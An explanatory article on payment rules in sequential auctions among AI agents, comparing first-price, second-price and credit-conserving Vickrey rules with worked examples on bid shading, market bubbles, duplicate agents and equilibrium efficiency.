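# First-price, second-price and credit-conserving Vickrey payment rules in sequential auctions between AI agents

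## How a task is sold step by step, and the three payment rules

A sequential auction splits a long task among many independent AI agents without a central planner. At every step, the agents bid for the task in its current state. The highest bidder buys it, does one piece of work on it, and sells the result in the next auction. The idea dates back to rule-based learning programs of the 1980s, and researchers now apply it to language-model agents, each with its own skills and running costs.

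Such a market uses prices to choose which agent works next and to pay earlier agents for work whose value becomes clear only when the task succeeds or fails. How well this works depends on the payment rule, which sets what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Researchers have compared three rules: first-price, second-price, and credit-conserving Vickrey (CCV), named after the economist William Vickrey.

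### One step of the market

The item for sale is the state, meaning the task as it stands at one step. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built a market of this kind out of large language models. Their state can be any text or structured data, such as a user's question, a half-finished translation, or a file of evidence that earlier agents have gathered.

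The platform, which runs the auctions, first determines which agents are eligible to bid on the state. A Spanish-to-English translator, for example, would not be eligible for a French text. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a wake-up condition, a prompt that makes the underlying model answer yes or no on whether the agent should act now. Eligible agents then bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the agent that produced the state, which is the winner of the previous auction. The losers pay nothing and receive nothing. The first winner of a task has no predecessor, and in Qi and colleagues' system it pays the house.

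The winner then calls its model or runs a search, pays for the computing, and produces a new state. The platform auctions that state, and the agent that just bought becomes the seller. In each sale, the seller is called the upstream agent and the buyer is called the downstream agent.

The chain ends when an agent's work completes the task. That agent has nothing to resell and collects the task's reward instead. The auction can also determine when work stops. In a market that Gemp and colleagues set up for mathematics problems, one agent only submits the current answer, and it bids against agents that would check or improve that answer. The task ends when the submitter bids the most, so reasoning continues only when some agent values another round more than the submitter values stopping.

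### Profit and valuation

An agent's profit on one transaction has three parts: any reward it collects, plus its resale income, minus the price it paid. Gemp and colleagues write this as

$$U_{i,t} = r_t + P^{\text{in}}_t - P^{\text{out}}_t$$

where $U_{i,t}$ is the profit of agent $i$ at step $t$, $P^{\text{out}}_t$ is the price it pays for the state and $P^{\text{in}}_t$ is what it receives when it sells the next one. The reward $r_t$ includes the cost of the work as a negative amount. At a middle step there is usually no payoff from the task yet, so $r_t$ is simply minus the cost. At the last step $r_t$ is the task's reward minus the cost, and resale income is zero.

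The valuation is the same sum without the price. It measures what winning the state is worth to the agent, which is the reward plus expected resale income, minus cost. The agent can only estimate the resale income because it has to bid before it knows how good its output will be and before any downstream agent has bid on that output. If it pays 0.70 for a state, spends 0.02 on the work, and the next auction brings in only 0.50, it loses 0.22 and is not compensated.

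Two agents can value the same state differently. One may cost less to run, as a small model does compared with one a hundred times its size, or it may produce better output, which attracts higher bids at the next step. Most of the papers also multiply next-step income by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, because reinforcement learning conventionally counts later rewards for a little less. In the examples below, $\gamma$ is 1.

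### How resale carries a final reward back

Gemp and colleagues tested their market on a translation puzzle in which each agent translates between one pair of languages at a fixed cost. The goal is to translate a French text into Korean, and success earns $1.00. Translating French directly into English costs $0.50. Going through Spanish costs $0.01 for French to Spanish and $0.01 for Spanish to English. English to Korean costs $0.02.

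What a text is worth to an agent depends on what the agent can earn from translating it, so the calculation starts at the end of the chain. The English-to-Korean agent will collect 1.00 and spend 0.02, so the English text is worth 0.98 to it. If it bids 0.98 and the seller receives all of that, the Spanish-to-English agent gets 0.98 for work that cost 0.01, so the Spanish text is worth 0.97 to it. By the same arithmetic, the French original is worth 0.96 to the French-to-Spanish agent. The direct French-to-English agent could also resell English text for 0.98, but its cost is 0.50, so the French original is worth only 0.48 to it. It therefore loses the first auction, and the task takes the cheaper route through Spanish without any agent comparing routes.

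The winning bid of 0.96 in the first auction also equals the reward of 1.00 minus the 0.04 cost of the cheapest route. In reinforcement learning, this number is called a Q-value, the total future reward to expect from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. When every agent bids its full valuation and the seller receives the whole winning bid, each bid equals the Q-value of letting that agent act, so the chain of sales computes what a central learning algorithm would otherwise have to compute.

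Agents that start out ignorant need several runs to learn what to bid. On the first successful run, only the last agent learns of the reward. On the next run it bids more, so the agent before it learns of the resale income. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, noted that credit moves back about one step per repetition, so an agent $n$ steps before the payoff waits roughly $n$ repetitions to receive it.

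These numbers assume that each agent bids the state's full value to it and that the seller receives the full payment. Under these assumptions, every agent in the chain makes zero profit. A self-interested agent would prefer to pay less than the state is worth to it, and the payment rules differ in how they handle this incentive.

### The three rules

Each rule uses only the two highest bids. The table shows all three rules for one auction in which the highest bid is 0.90 and the second-highest is 0.70.

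| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (bucket brigade) | highest bid: 0.90 | highest bid: 0.90 | nothing |
| Second-price (Vickrey with top-up) | second-highest bid: 0.70 | highest bid: 0.90 | the gap, or top-up: 0.20 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey (CCV) | second-highest bid: 0.70 | second-highest bid: 0.70 | nothing |

Suppose the winner's valuation is 0.90. It earns 0.20 under the second-price rule and under CCV, and nothing under the first-price rule. The first row is therefore the least realistic of the three, because an agent that pays its own bid has a reason to shade, which means to bid below its valuation and keep the difference. Under the first-price rule, the seller receives 0.90 only if the winner bids its full valuation. If the winner guesses that its rival will bid 0.70, it can bid 0.71, and the seller then receives 0.71.

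The seller's side matters just as much, because one auction's revenue feeds the valuations in the auction before it. Say the seller spent 0.05 on its work, and that it had foreseen these two bids. When it was itself bidding a step earlier, the state it bought was worth 0.85 to it under the second-price rule (0.90 less 0.05) and 0.65 under CCV (0.70 less 0.05). Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, set out the winner's profit under each rule side by side. With $b^{(1)}$ for the highest bid at a step and $b^{(2)}$ for the second-highest, the profits are

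$$\text{first-price:}\quad r_t + \gamma\, b^{(1)}_{t+1} - b^{(1)}_t$$

$$\text{second-price:}\quad r_t + \gamma\, b^{(1)}_{t+1} - b^{(2)}_t$$

$$\text{CCV:}\quad r_t + \gamma\, b^{(2)}_{t+1} - b^{(2)}_t$$

In each line, the first two terms are the valuation and the last is the price. The second-price rule differs from the first-price rule only in its price, and from CCV only in its valuation formula.

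The differences between the three rules depend on the gap between the top two bids. If a platform enters duplicate agents, meaning two or more that can do exactly the same work, and the top two bid 0.90, then every amount the buyer or seller handles in the table becomes 0.90 and the top-up disappears. Chang and colleagues rely on duplicate agents in their main theorem. At a single-buyer step, where only one agent has any use for the state, the missing second bid counts as zero, so the buyer pays nothing under the second-price rule or CCV. The seller gets the full bid from the platform under the second-price rule and nothing under CCV.

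### A trap in the names

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed setting the award price equal to the second-highest bid. In the sale he described, the buyer pays and the seller receives the same price. The highest bidder also wins and pays the second-highest bid in the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 10* and in the experiments of *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), where the bidders are language models. The ordinary second-price sale in economics is therefore credit-conserving Vickrey (CCV).

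The rule that Chang and colleagues call "Vickrey", and Gemp and colleagues "2nd-Price", has two prices, and a third party pays the difference between them. The claim that second-price auctions pass an agent's full value upstream depends on this top-up. An engineer who reads that claim and installs a standard second-price auction gets CCV, which has no top-up.

The term "credit-conserving" can also mislead. Credit is conserved when the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and this is true of the first-price rule too. Chang and colleagues also call their market with duplicates a "cloned Vickrey society", and they count all three payment rules as ways of implementing it, including the first-price rule, under which the winner pays its own bid.

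*Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020), an article for general readers by two of the same researchers, describes the market's currency as "grounded in the environment reward". That is strictly true of the first-price rule and CCV, where agents can only pass around money that the task pays out. Under the second-price rule, the platform also adds money, and the amount grows with the gap between the bids, whatever the task is worth.

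### From Holland's rules to language models

The market began as an answer to a problem in machine learning. When a long sequence of actions ends well, a learning program has to work out which early actions deserve credit for "setting the stage", as Holland put it. His programs, called classifier systems, consisted of many condition-action rules that posted messages to a common list. Each rule had a number called its strength, which worked like wealth. Rules whose conditions matched a posted message made bids, and the highest bidders posted messages of their own. Each winner's strength fell by the amount of its bid, which was divided equally among the rules whose messages had triggered it. Holland compared each rule to a middleman, and the environment, which supplied the payoff, to the ultimate consumer. A rule survived if its income from later rules at least covered what it paid to earlier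 ones.

This is the first-price payment, still also called the "bucket brigade". In Holland's system, each rule bid a fixed share of its strength, and the share was larger for rules with more specific conditions. The rules did not choose their bids, so shading did not arise. Several rules could also be active at once and split a payoff.

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, noted that Holland's economy could create money out of nothing. They credited a 1987 design by Schmidhuber as the first to enforce conservation of credit. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, proposed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his tests the market price came to estimate future reward, and the agent with the highest estimate acted next.

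Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, described the machine's payments in the form that later papers kept. One agent at a time owns the whole world. It pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the winning bid in the next auction. They held that everything must have an owner, that trades must be voluntary, and that whatever one agent pays, another must receive. They objected to Holland's shared payoffs because an agent could profit by being active when a reward arrived, even if its action did harm.

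Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke the conservation of money. The agents learned to exploit whatever created money and left the hard problems unsolved. When too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed into nearly random agents. They did not test a top-up, which is a particular way of adding money, so their finding raises a concern about the second-price rule but doesn't settle whether it works.

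The economy solved almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods tested stopped at 8. Others had trouble repeating this result. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the machine, found that it typically stalled at stacks of about 5, and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art".

Despite this earlier work, according to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that self-interested bidding in such a market leads to the best overall result. They proved it in 2020 by changing the price from the winner's own bid to the second-highest bid and adding duplicate agents to eliminate the top-up. They also compared the three payment rules in small simulated worlds, where CCV with duplicates did best.

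Researchers revived the idea with language models in 2026. Qi and colleagues returned to the Hayek machine with agents that differ only in their prompts. Each agent's bid is fixed at the first step where the agent is eligible, slightly above the best competing bid, so that every newcomer gets one trial. Payments follow the first-price rule, but agents cannot shade their bids because the bids never change. Gemp and colleagues made bidding strategic by training a small neural network for each agent to estimate valuations and set bids, leaving the language models unchanged. They compared all three payment rules. They also rejected the duplicate agents used in 2020 as unrealistic, because with perfect duplicates the winner earns nothing and has no reason to take part, and an owner who copies its own agent eliminates its own profit margin.

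### What counts as a good rule

To judge a payment rule, we need to predict how agents will bid under it. In game theory, a best response is the bid that earns an agent the most, given the others' bids. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's bid is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own bid alone. Agents usually do not know each other's valuations, so Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) use Bayes-Nash equilibrium in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, a study of single auctions between AI agents. In this version, each agent knows only how likely the others' possible valuations are and makes the bid that is best on average.

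A dominant strategy is a best response whatever the others do, which makes it stronger than an equilibrium bid. A payment rule is truthful if bidding one's full valuation is a dominant strategy.

An example from Chang and colleagues shows that a Nash equilibrium can include a foolish bid. Two agents bid for a state, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The state is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second. The first bids 100 and the second bids 0, so the first wins, pays nothing and earns 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100 and paying 100 for something worth 2. Neither agent can gain by changing its bid alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the first agent's bid is weakly dominated, which means that another bid never does worse and sometimes does better. If the second agent had bid 50, the first would have lost 49 by bidding 100 and nothing by bidding 1.

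In this equilibrium the wrong agent also gets the work. Economists measure that loss in terms of welfare, the total value created, which is rewards minus the costs of the work. Payments between agents cancel out, and so does a top-up, since the platform loses what the seller gains. In a single sale, welfare is the winner's valuation, here 1 where 2 was possible. Adding up valuations along a chain would overcount, because each one already includes the next agent's payment. The welfare of the French-to-Korean task is 0.96, even though three agents in a row valued the text at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98.

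Efficiency is the share of the best possible welfare that a market achieves, and the price of anarchy is that share in the worst equilibrium. Shading a bid below the agent's valuation can lower efficiency. Suppose one agent values a task at 0.90 and bids 0.65, while its rival values it at 0.70 and bids 0.66. The rival wins, and welfare falls by 0.20. If both had shaded by the same proportion, the agent with the higher valuation would still have won. In a single auction, shading therefore lowers welfare only when it changes the order of the bids.

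In a chain it also does harm by reducing sellers' revenue. The seller does not get the money the buyer keeps, and upstream agents need resale income to cover their costs. A rule can choose the right agent at every step and still fail if too little money comes back to the agents that did the early work. Under the second-price rule, the platform must also fund the top-up.

Truthfulness also has practical value. An agent whose best bid is its own valuation does not need to model its rivals, and the platform can read from the bids what each agent expects its work to bring in. Chang and colleagues proved their truthfulness results for short-sighted agents, which maximise profit on the current transaction and ignore how their bids might change later auctions.

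## Bidding under the second-price rule: when the true value is the best bid

Under the second-price rule, an agent's bid decides whether it wins, but the price is the highest rival bid, which the agent cannot influence. Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding depends on the agent having no control over the price. The argument is complete for a single auction but weaker for a chain of auctions, because what a state is worth to an agent then depends on what other agents will bid later.

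### Vickrey's argument, case by case

Suppose a state is worth 0.90 to an agent. Only the highest rival bid matters, and the agent does not know it. The table shows the agent's profit if it bids too low (0.75), truthfully (0.90) or too high (1.10).

| Best rival bid | Profit if it bids 0.75 | Profit if it bids 0.90 | Profit if it bids 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0 (loses) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
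| 1.00 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | −0.10 |
| 1.20 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |

The low bid doesn't reduce the price when it wins, because the agent pays the rival's 0.60 either way. It changes the outcome only when the rival bids between 0.75 and 0.90, and then the agent misses a profitable purchase. With the high bid, the outcome changes only when the rival bids between 0.90 and 1.10, and the agent then pays more than the state is worth to it. A rival's bid can fall between 0.90 and any other untruthful bid too, so truthful bidding is the only dominant strategy.

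The same strategy works best in an ascending auction, as Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* explains. A bidder stays in until the price reaches its valuation, and the winner pays roughly the price at which the last rival dropped out.

The argument for bidding one's true value assumes that the price is a rival's actual bid. Trivedi and colleagues list the need to trust the auctioneer among the weaknesses of truthful rules. If the true second bid is 0.70 and the platform reports 0.88, the winner overpays by 0.18. Under the second-price rule, the platform saves that 0.18 on its top-up, so it has a motive to cheat.

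The agent must also know its own valuation. A truthful bid reports the agent's estimate, which may be wrong. *MarketBench* (2026), a study of AI agents as market participants, argues more generally that market mechanisms work when agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately.

### From one auction to a chain

Chang and colleagues took several steps to extend the argument to a chain. Their first result involves no payments. If every agent bids the Q-value of its action, the highest bidder at each step is the agent whose action leads to the highest total reward, so the market follows the best possible policy. Baum had noted this informally in 1996. The designer then has to make agents want to bid their Q-values.

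If each agent's valuation of a state equals its Q-value, Vickrey's argument applies to each auction separately, and bidding the Q-value is the dominant strategy. This result has little practical use on its own, because a platform that already had the Q-values could pick the right agent without an auction.

When resale income determines the valuations, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy, as a two-step chain shows.

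In a sequence of auctions, an agent may have no single bid that is best against everything later bidders might do. Suppose a finished report pays 1.00. In the first auction, research agents compete to gather a file of evidence, which costs agent A 0.05 and agent B 0.15. In the second, writing agents compete to turn the file into the report, which costs agent C 0.10 and agent D 0.30. If C bids its full 0.90 for the file, the file is worth 0.85 to A after its costs. If C bids only 0.50, the file is worth 0.45 to A, so if A bids 0.85 and B bids 0.75, A pays 0.75 and loses 0.30. If C were going to bid 2.00, A should bid 1.95.

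Bidding 0.85 is still A's best response if the writers bid truthfully. Chang and colleagues therefore proved a weaker result, that every agent bidding its Q-value is a Nash equilibrium. They strengthened it for chains of limited length by deleting weakly dominated bids, starting from the last auction.

In the example, C has nothing to resell, so the file is worth 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 to C whatever anyone else does. It is worth 0.70 to D by the same arithmetic. By Vickrey's argument, every other bid by C and D is weakly dominated, so we can delete it. The researchers then know that the file will sell for 0.90, of which C pays 0.70 and the platform adds 0.20.

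Valuations in the first auction are now fixed too, at 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B, and a second round of deletion leaves each agent only the bid equal to its valuation. A wins and pays 0.75. Welfare is the reward of 1.00 minus costs of 0.05 and 0.10, which is 0.85, the same as A's bid.

The same procedure works backwards through any finite chain, one round per step, and leaves Q-value bidding as the only equilibrium. It must start from a last step, which a platform can guarantee by capping the number of steps. Gemp and colleagues capped it at eight in a simulated market for news research.

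The conclusion also needs stronger assumptions than Vickrey's argument does. A dominant strategy is best even against rivals who bid foolishly, but A's bid of 0.85 is best only if the writers avoid dominated bids. In a ten-step chain, the first agent must rely on sensible bidding in nine later auctions. The proof treats every sale as a separate game, so it does not cover an agent that gains by bidding on its own output.

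### Other equilibria

The theorem establishes that truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but other equilibria exist. In Chang and colleagues' example, two agents with valuations of 1 and 2 are in equilibrium when they bid 100 and 0 respectively. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives a general version for bidders whose valuations lie between 0 and 1, in which one bidder always bids 1 and the rest always bid 0. The high bidder wins every auction and pays nothing, and the others could win only by paying 1 for an item they value at less.

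The loss can be arbitrarily large. With valuations of 1 and 1,000, the same pattern would yield only one thousandth of the possible welfare. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015) notes that this can happen even with a single item for sale, and that theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming that nobody bids above their valuation.

Deleting weakly dominated bids also excludes them. But agents that learn by trial and error abandon a bad bid only when it lowers their payoff, and an agent that bids 100 pays nothing while its rival bids 0. A losing agent may also have no reason to change its bid. If writer D is sure that C will bid 0.90, every bid below that earns D nothing, although D's choice changes what C pays.

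Bidders' beliefs about their rivals therefore matter, and *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) works out when those beliefs rule out such bids. Suppose D thinks its best rival might value the file at only 0.75. Bidding 0.85 is then risky, because D could win and pay 0.75 for something worth 0.70 to it. Chang and colleagues created a similar uncertainty in one simulation by removing a random subset of agents in every round. They did this to let every agent win sometimes and learn its own valuation, but it also meant that no agent could count on a particular rival being there.

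### How an overbid becomes a bubble

An overbid does no harm in a single auction if the right agent wins, because the price is still the second-highest bid. But in a chain of auctions, the second-price rule gives the seller the full winning bid, so an overbid raises what earlier agents expect to earn. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

Suppose the report-writing example has two more agents. Researcher F gathers a different kind of file at a cost of 0.40, and only writer G can use it. G also spends 0.10 on the writing, so F's file is worth 0.90 to G. If G bids 0.90, winning the first auction is worth 0.50 to F, and A still wins it with a bid of 0.85.

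If G bids 3.00 instead of 0.90, it still pays nothing because it has no rival, and its profit is still 0.90. But F now expects to sell its file for 3.00, so the original state is worth 2.60 to F. F outbids A, pays 0.85 and makes a profit of 1.75. Welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.50 because the task is done by the more expensive route, and the platform pays F 3.00 for work on a task whose entire reward is 1.00.

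Every agent in this example is playing a best response in its own transaction, so this is also an equilibrium. G does not learn from experience to bid truthfully, because a truthful bid would earn it the same profit.

The example also shows why the assumption of short-sighted agents matters. If G bids truthfully, A wins the first auction and G never gets any work. A short-sighted G ignores this, but an agent that planned ahead would have a reason to overbid.

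### Duplicate agents

Chang and colleagues address this by entering a duplicate of every agent. A duplicate has the same Q-value as its original, so the two tie when both bid truthfully, and the winner of a tie pays its own bid, as *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains. In the example, G and its duplicate would both bid 0.90, and F would receive that amount with no top-up.

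The main theorem is that, in a market with duplicates, it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid its Q-value, and each winner then pays what it bid. Because price and bid are equal, the winner's profit follows the first-price formula. Truthful bids make this profit zero on average, so each winning bid equals the expected sum of the reward and the discounted top bid at the next step. This is the Bellman equation, which defines Q-values in reinforcement learning. Each agent can therefore learn from its own transactions alone, and the market still solves the full problem.

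Untruthful equilibria can exist even when agents have duplicates. Suppose G bids 3.00 and its duplicate bids 0.90. G wins, pays 0.90 and earns nothing, the same as it would earn by bidding truthfully. Neither G nor its duplicate can gain by changing its bid, so the bubble is still an equilibrium. F still receives 3.00, and the platform still has to add 2.10.

Duplicates make overbidding risky. If the duplicate's bid also drifts up to 2.00, G pays 2.00 for a state worth 0.90 to it and loses 1.10. Chang and colleagues strengthened this effect by giving each pair a shared bidding network and drawing both bids at random from the same distribution, so any upward drift affects both agents and the winner pays for it. They found little difference in overall performance when each duplicate had its own network. Duplicates did not fully protect against overbidding, since bubbles still appeared in one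 of their simulations that combined them with the second-price rule.

A pair of duplicates also has a weakness: if one shades its bid, the other pays less. *Robust implementation* shows that when two or more bidders share the second-highest valuation, the price falls only if all of them shade. A third copy would therefore prevent any one agent from lowering the price by shading its bid.

### The zero-profit objection

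The winner's average profit is zero, which is why the Bellman equation holds in this market and also why Gemp and colleagues reject exact duplicates. An agent that stays out also earns zero but takes no risk, which they call the participation barrier.

Suppose an agent finishes a task that pays 1.00 on success. It succeeds 95% of the time and spends 0.05 on each attempt, so the state is worth 0.90 to it. A duplicate also bids 0.90, so the winner pays 0.90. The winner gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, for an average profit of zero. It needs enough capital to cover the losses, and it never earns back what its owner spent on building it.

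Duplicates will not appear on their own either. Writer C earns 0.20 per task because its nearest rival values the file at 0.70, and a second copy of C would remove that profit by raising the price to C's full value. Gemp and colleagues add that owners will try to stop competitors from copying their agents.

The objection that duplicate agents earn zero profit matters less when one organisation owns every agent. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, profit is only a training signal, and no agent decides whether to join. A company that routes work among its own models could also enter duplicates and ignore the zero profit. The objection is much stronger in an open market, where outside owners have costs to recover.

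A platform could try to keep the duplicates and pay owners to take part. A flat payment to every registered agent leaves truthful bidding optimal, because the agent receives it whatever it bids. The payment formula in *Inference Auctions* (2026) allows for this with a term that depends only on other participants' bids and so does not change anyone's best bid. But the platform has to fund the payments, and the payments would attract owners who enter useless agents just to collect them.

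A bonus for each win would not work. With a bonus of 0.05, the state in the last example would be worth 0.95 to each duplicate, and both would bid 0.95. The winner would again make zero profit, and the seller would receive the bonus.

The other reply, which Gemp and colleagues chose, is to use near-duplicates, agents that do the same job with different costs, prompts or data. In their translation market, competing agents had running costs up to 50% above or below a base level. The cheapest or best agent then keeps a margin, so its owner has a reason to enter the market and improve the agent.

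Agents of this kind may already be common. Trivedi and colleagues compared groups of four language models on a large set of prompts. On average, the second-highest valuation was 7.7% below the highest in a group of similar general-purpose models, and 35.6% below it in a group with one strong general model and three weaker specialists.

Under the second-price rule, however, the platform still pays a top-up when agents are near-duplicates. With truthful bids, the winner's profit and the top-up both equal the difference between the top two bids, so C earns 0.20 and the platform pays 0.20. Exact duplicates eliminate both amounts, and near-duplicates reduce both equally. Any profit left to attract owners therefore comes out of the platform's budget.

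Near-duplicates do not prevent bubbles either. An agent that values a state at 0.90 and faces a rival bidding 0.85 can still bid 3.00 and pay 0.85, while the seller receives 3.00. Gemp and colleagues made the first-price rule their default partly because the platform's payments have no upper limit.

A platform could also provide competition by entering its own model. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that it do this, publicly announce what each task is worth to the model, and bid exactly that amount. They analysed this for first-price auctions, but the idea also applies under the second-price rule. Owners would not need to copy their own agents, and an outside agent would keep the margin by which it beats the platform's model. A sole buyer such as G would also have a rival, provided that the platform's model can do G's work.

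### Truthful rules in other agent markets

The problems with bubbles and duplicates come from resale. When a platform sells a job only once, no bidder's valuation depends on later bids, and truthful bidding can remain a dominant strategy.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies such a market, in which language model providers choose how much computing to use on an answer and charge users for it. In one example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The first provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or 90% at a cost of $1.00. Its rival can reach 50% at a cost of $0.50, or 95% at a cost of $10. If both add a 25% margin to their costs, the user always prefers the first provider. That provider earns about $0.06 on its cheap option and $0.25 on its expensive one, so it chooses the expensive one, even though the extra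 accuracy is worth $0.40 to the user and costs $0.75 to produce.

The proposed mechanism is a reverse auction, in which providers compete to sell. Each provider bids a quality and a price, and the offer with the highest net value (its value to the user minus its price) wins. The user pays the value of the winner's quality minus the net value of the runner-up's offer. In the example, the rival's best offer has a net value of $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. The first provider would receive $0.90 for the cheap option and make a profit of $0.65, or receive $1.30 for the expensive one and make $0.30. It now prefers the cheap option, and welfare rises from $0.80 to $1.15.

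Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that each provider's dominant strategy is to choose the level of computing that creates the most value net of cost and to bid its true cost as the price. The platform must be able to check the quality that providers report. In tests with open-weight models, they found that the existing pay-for-compute market can be up to 19% inefficient. However, the auction can leave users worse off. In the example, the user keeps $0.50 of value, compared with $0.55 if it bought the expensive option at the ordinary price.

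Other systems use Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, which extend the second-price idea beyond a single item. Each participant pays for the loss its bid causes the others. With one item, the winner displaces the runner-up and pays the runner-up's valuation, as in an ordinary second-price auction. In *Inference Auctions*, a model provider uses VCG payments when scheduling users' requests. The provider picks the schedule with the highest total value from a fixed set, and truthful bidding is optimal.

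Making truthful bidding the best strategy can require changing how work is assigned. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) studies a market that matches computing jobs to providers. The matching method with the highest welfare lets providers gain by overstating their costs. The paper instead proposes giving each job to the cheapest provider able to do it, with a second-price payment, so that short-sighted providers do best by reporting their true costs.

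For multi-step tasks, some researchers avoid resale. In *Markets, Not Planners*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use VCG auctions to coordinate language-model agents. Contractors bid for tasks and can subcontract parts of them. According to Gemp and colleagues, one central model estimates the value of the work and the agents estimate only their own costs, so no agent has to predict a resale price.

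*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a mechanism called Star, which collects cost reports from all providers and computes every assignment and payment together. Truthful reporting maximises each provider's profit, and every truthful provider at least covers its costs. If the platform's assumptions about the distribution of costs are correct, Star also has the lowest expected total payment among truthful rules that cover providers' costs. With Star, the platform must fix the workflow in advance, whereas in a sequential auction the bids determine which kind of work comes next.

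## Bidding under the first-price rule: how far to shade and what it costs

Under the first-price rule, an agent has to shade its bid to make a profit, but a lower bid wins less often. The best amount of shading depends on what the rivals will bid, so no bid is best in every situation and the rule is not truthful.

The first-price rule still has advantages for a bidder. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an agent that bids below its valuation profits on average when it wins, whatever the others do, and doesn't have to trust the platform to report a rival's bid honestly. Inflating a bubble also becomes expensive. Writer G, which could bid 3.00 under the second-price rule and pay nothing, would now pay 3.00 for a file worth 0.90 to it.

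### The best bid against given rivals

Let $v$ be the agent's valuation, $b$ its bid and $W(b)$ the chance that $b$ is the highest bid. On average the agent earns

$$(v-b)\,W(b)$$

A higher bid reduces the first factor, the profit from winning, and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best bid:

$$b = v - \frac{W(b)}{W'(b)}$$

Here $W'(b)$ is the rate at which the chance of winning grows as the bid rises. An agent should shade heavily if it already wins often and a higher bid would add little to its chances, and lightly if a slightly higher bid would beat many more rivals.

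Suppose writer C values the file at 0.90 and thinks the best rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.80. A bid of 0.70 wins 87.5% of the time and earns 0.20 per win, or 0.175 on average. A bid of 0.30 wins 37.5% of the time and earns 0.225 on average. The formula gives a bid of 0.45, which wins 56% of the time and earns 0.253 on average.

### Why equal shading does no harm

Rivals also shade their bids, so in equilibrium each agent's bid must be a best response to the others' bids. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) solves the simplest case, in which $n$ agents have independent valuations drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1.

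Suppose that every rival bids a fraction $k$ of its valuation. A bid of $b$ beats one rival if that rival's valuation is below $b/k$, which happens with probability $b/k$, so it beats all $n-1$ rivals with probability $(b/k)^{n-1}$. The agent maximises

$$(v-b)\left(\frac{b}{k}\right)^{n-1}$$

The derivative is zero when $(n-1)(v-b)=b$, which gives

$$b=\frac{n-1}{n}\,v$$

The best response does not depend on the fraction $k$, so if every agent bids $(n-1)/n$ of its valuation, each is making its best response. This is the only equilibrium. The table applies this bid to an agent that values a state at 0.90.

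| Number of agents | Share of valuation bid | Bid | Profit if it wins | Chance of winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 90% | 0.405 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.675 | 0.225 | 73% | 0.164 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 39% | 0.035 |

When valuations are uniformly distributed, every agent shades by the same fraction, so the agent with the highest valuation still wins, and the average price is the same as in an ordinary second-price auction. Both results also hold for other distributions, as long as all agents draw their valuations independently from the same one, because they then all use the same bidding formula.

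### When one agent is stronger

Agents in a real market differ, and an agent that usually faces weaker rivals can afford to shade more than they do. Kaplan and Zamir (2006), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, give exact bids for two agents whose valuations are uniform over different ranges. Suppose a weak agent's valuation lies between 0 and 4/5 and a strong agent's between 0 and 4/3. Their formula then reduces to

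$$v_{\text{weak}}=\frac{2b}{1+b^2},\qquad v_{\text{strong}}=\frac{2b}{1-b^2}$$

where each expression is the valuation at which that agent bids $b$.

We can check the weak agent's bid with the same method as before. A bid of $b$ wins if the strong agent's valuation is below $2b/(1-b^2)$, which happens with probability proportional to $b/(1-b^2)$. Maximising $(v-b)\,b/(1-b^2)$ gives $v=2b/(1+b^2)$, which matches the formula. We can check the strong agent's bid the same way.

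| Bid | Weak agent's valuation | Strong agent's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| 0.20 | 0.385 | 0.417 |
| 0.30 | 0.550 | 0.659 |
| 0.40 | 0.690 | 0.952 |
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 1.333 |

A weak agent with a valuation of 0.69 bids 0.40. A strong agent with a valuation of 0.90 bids 0.38, so the weak agent wins and welfare is 0.69 instead of 0.90. The strong agent loses to a bid of 0.40 at any valuation below 0.95.

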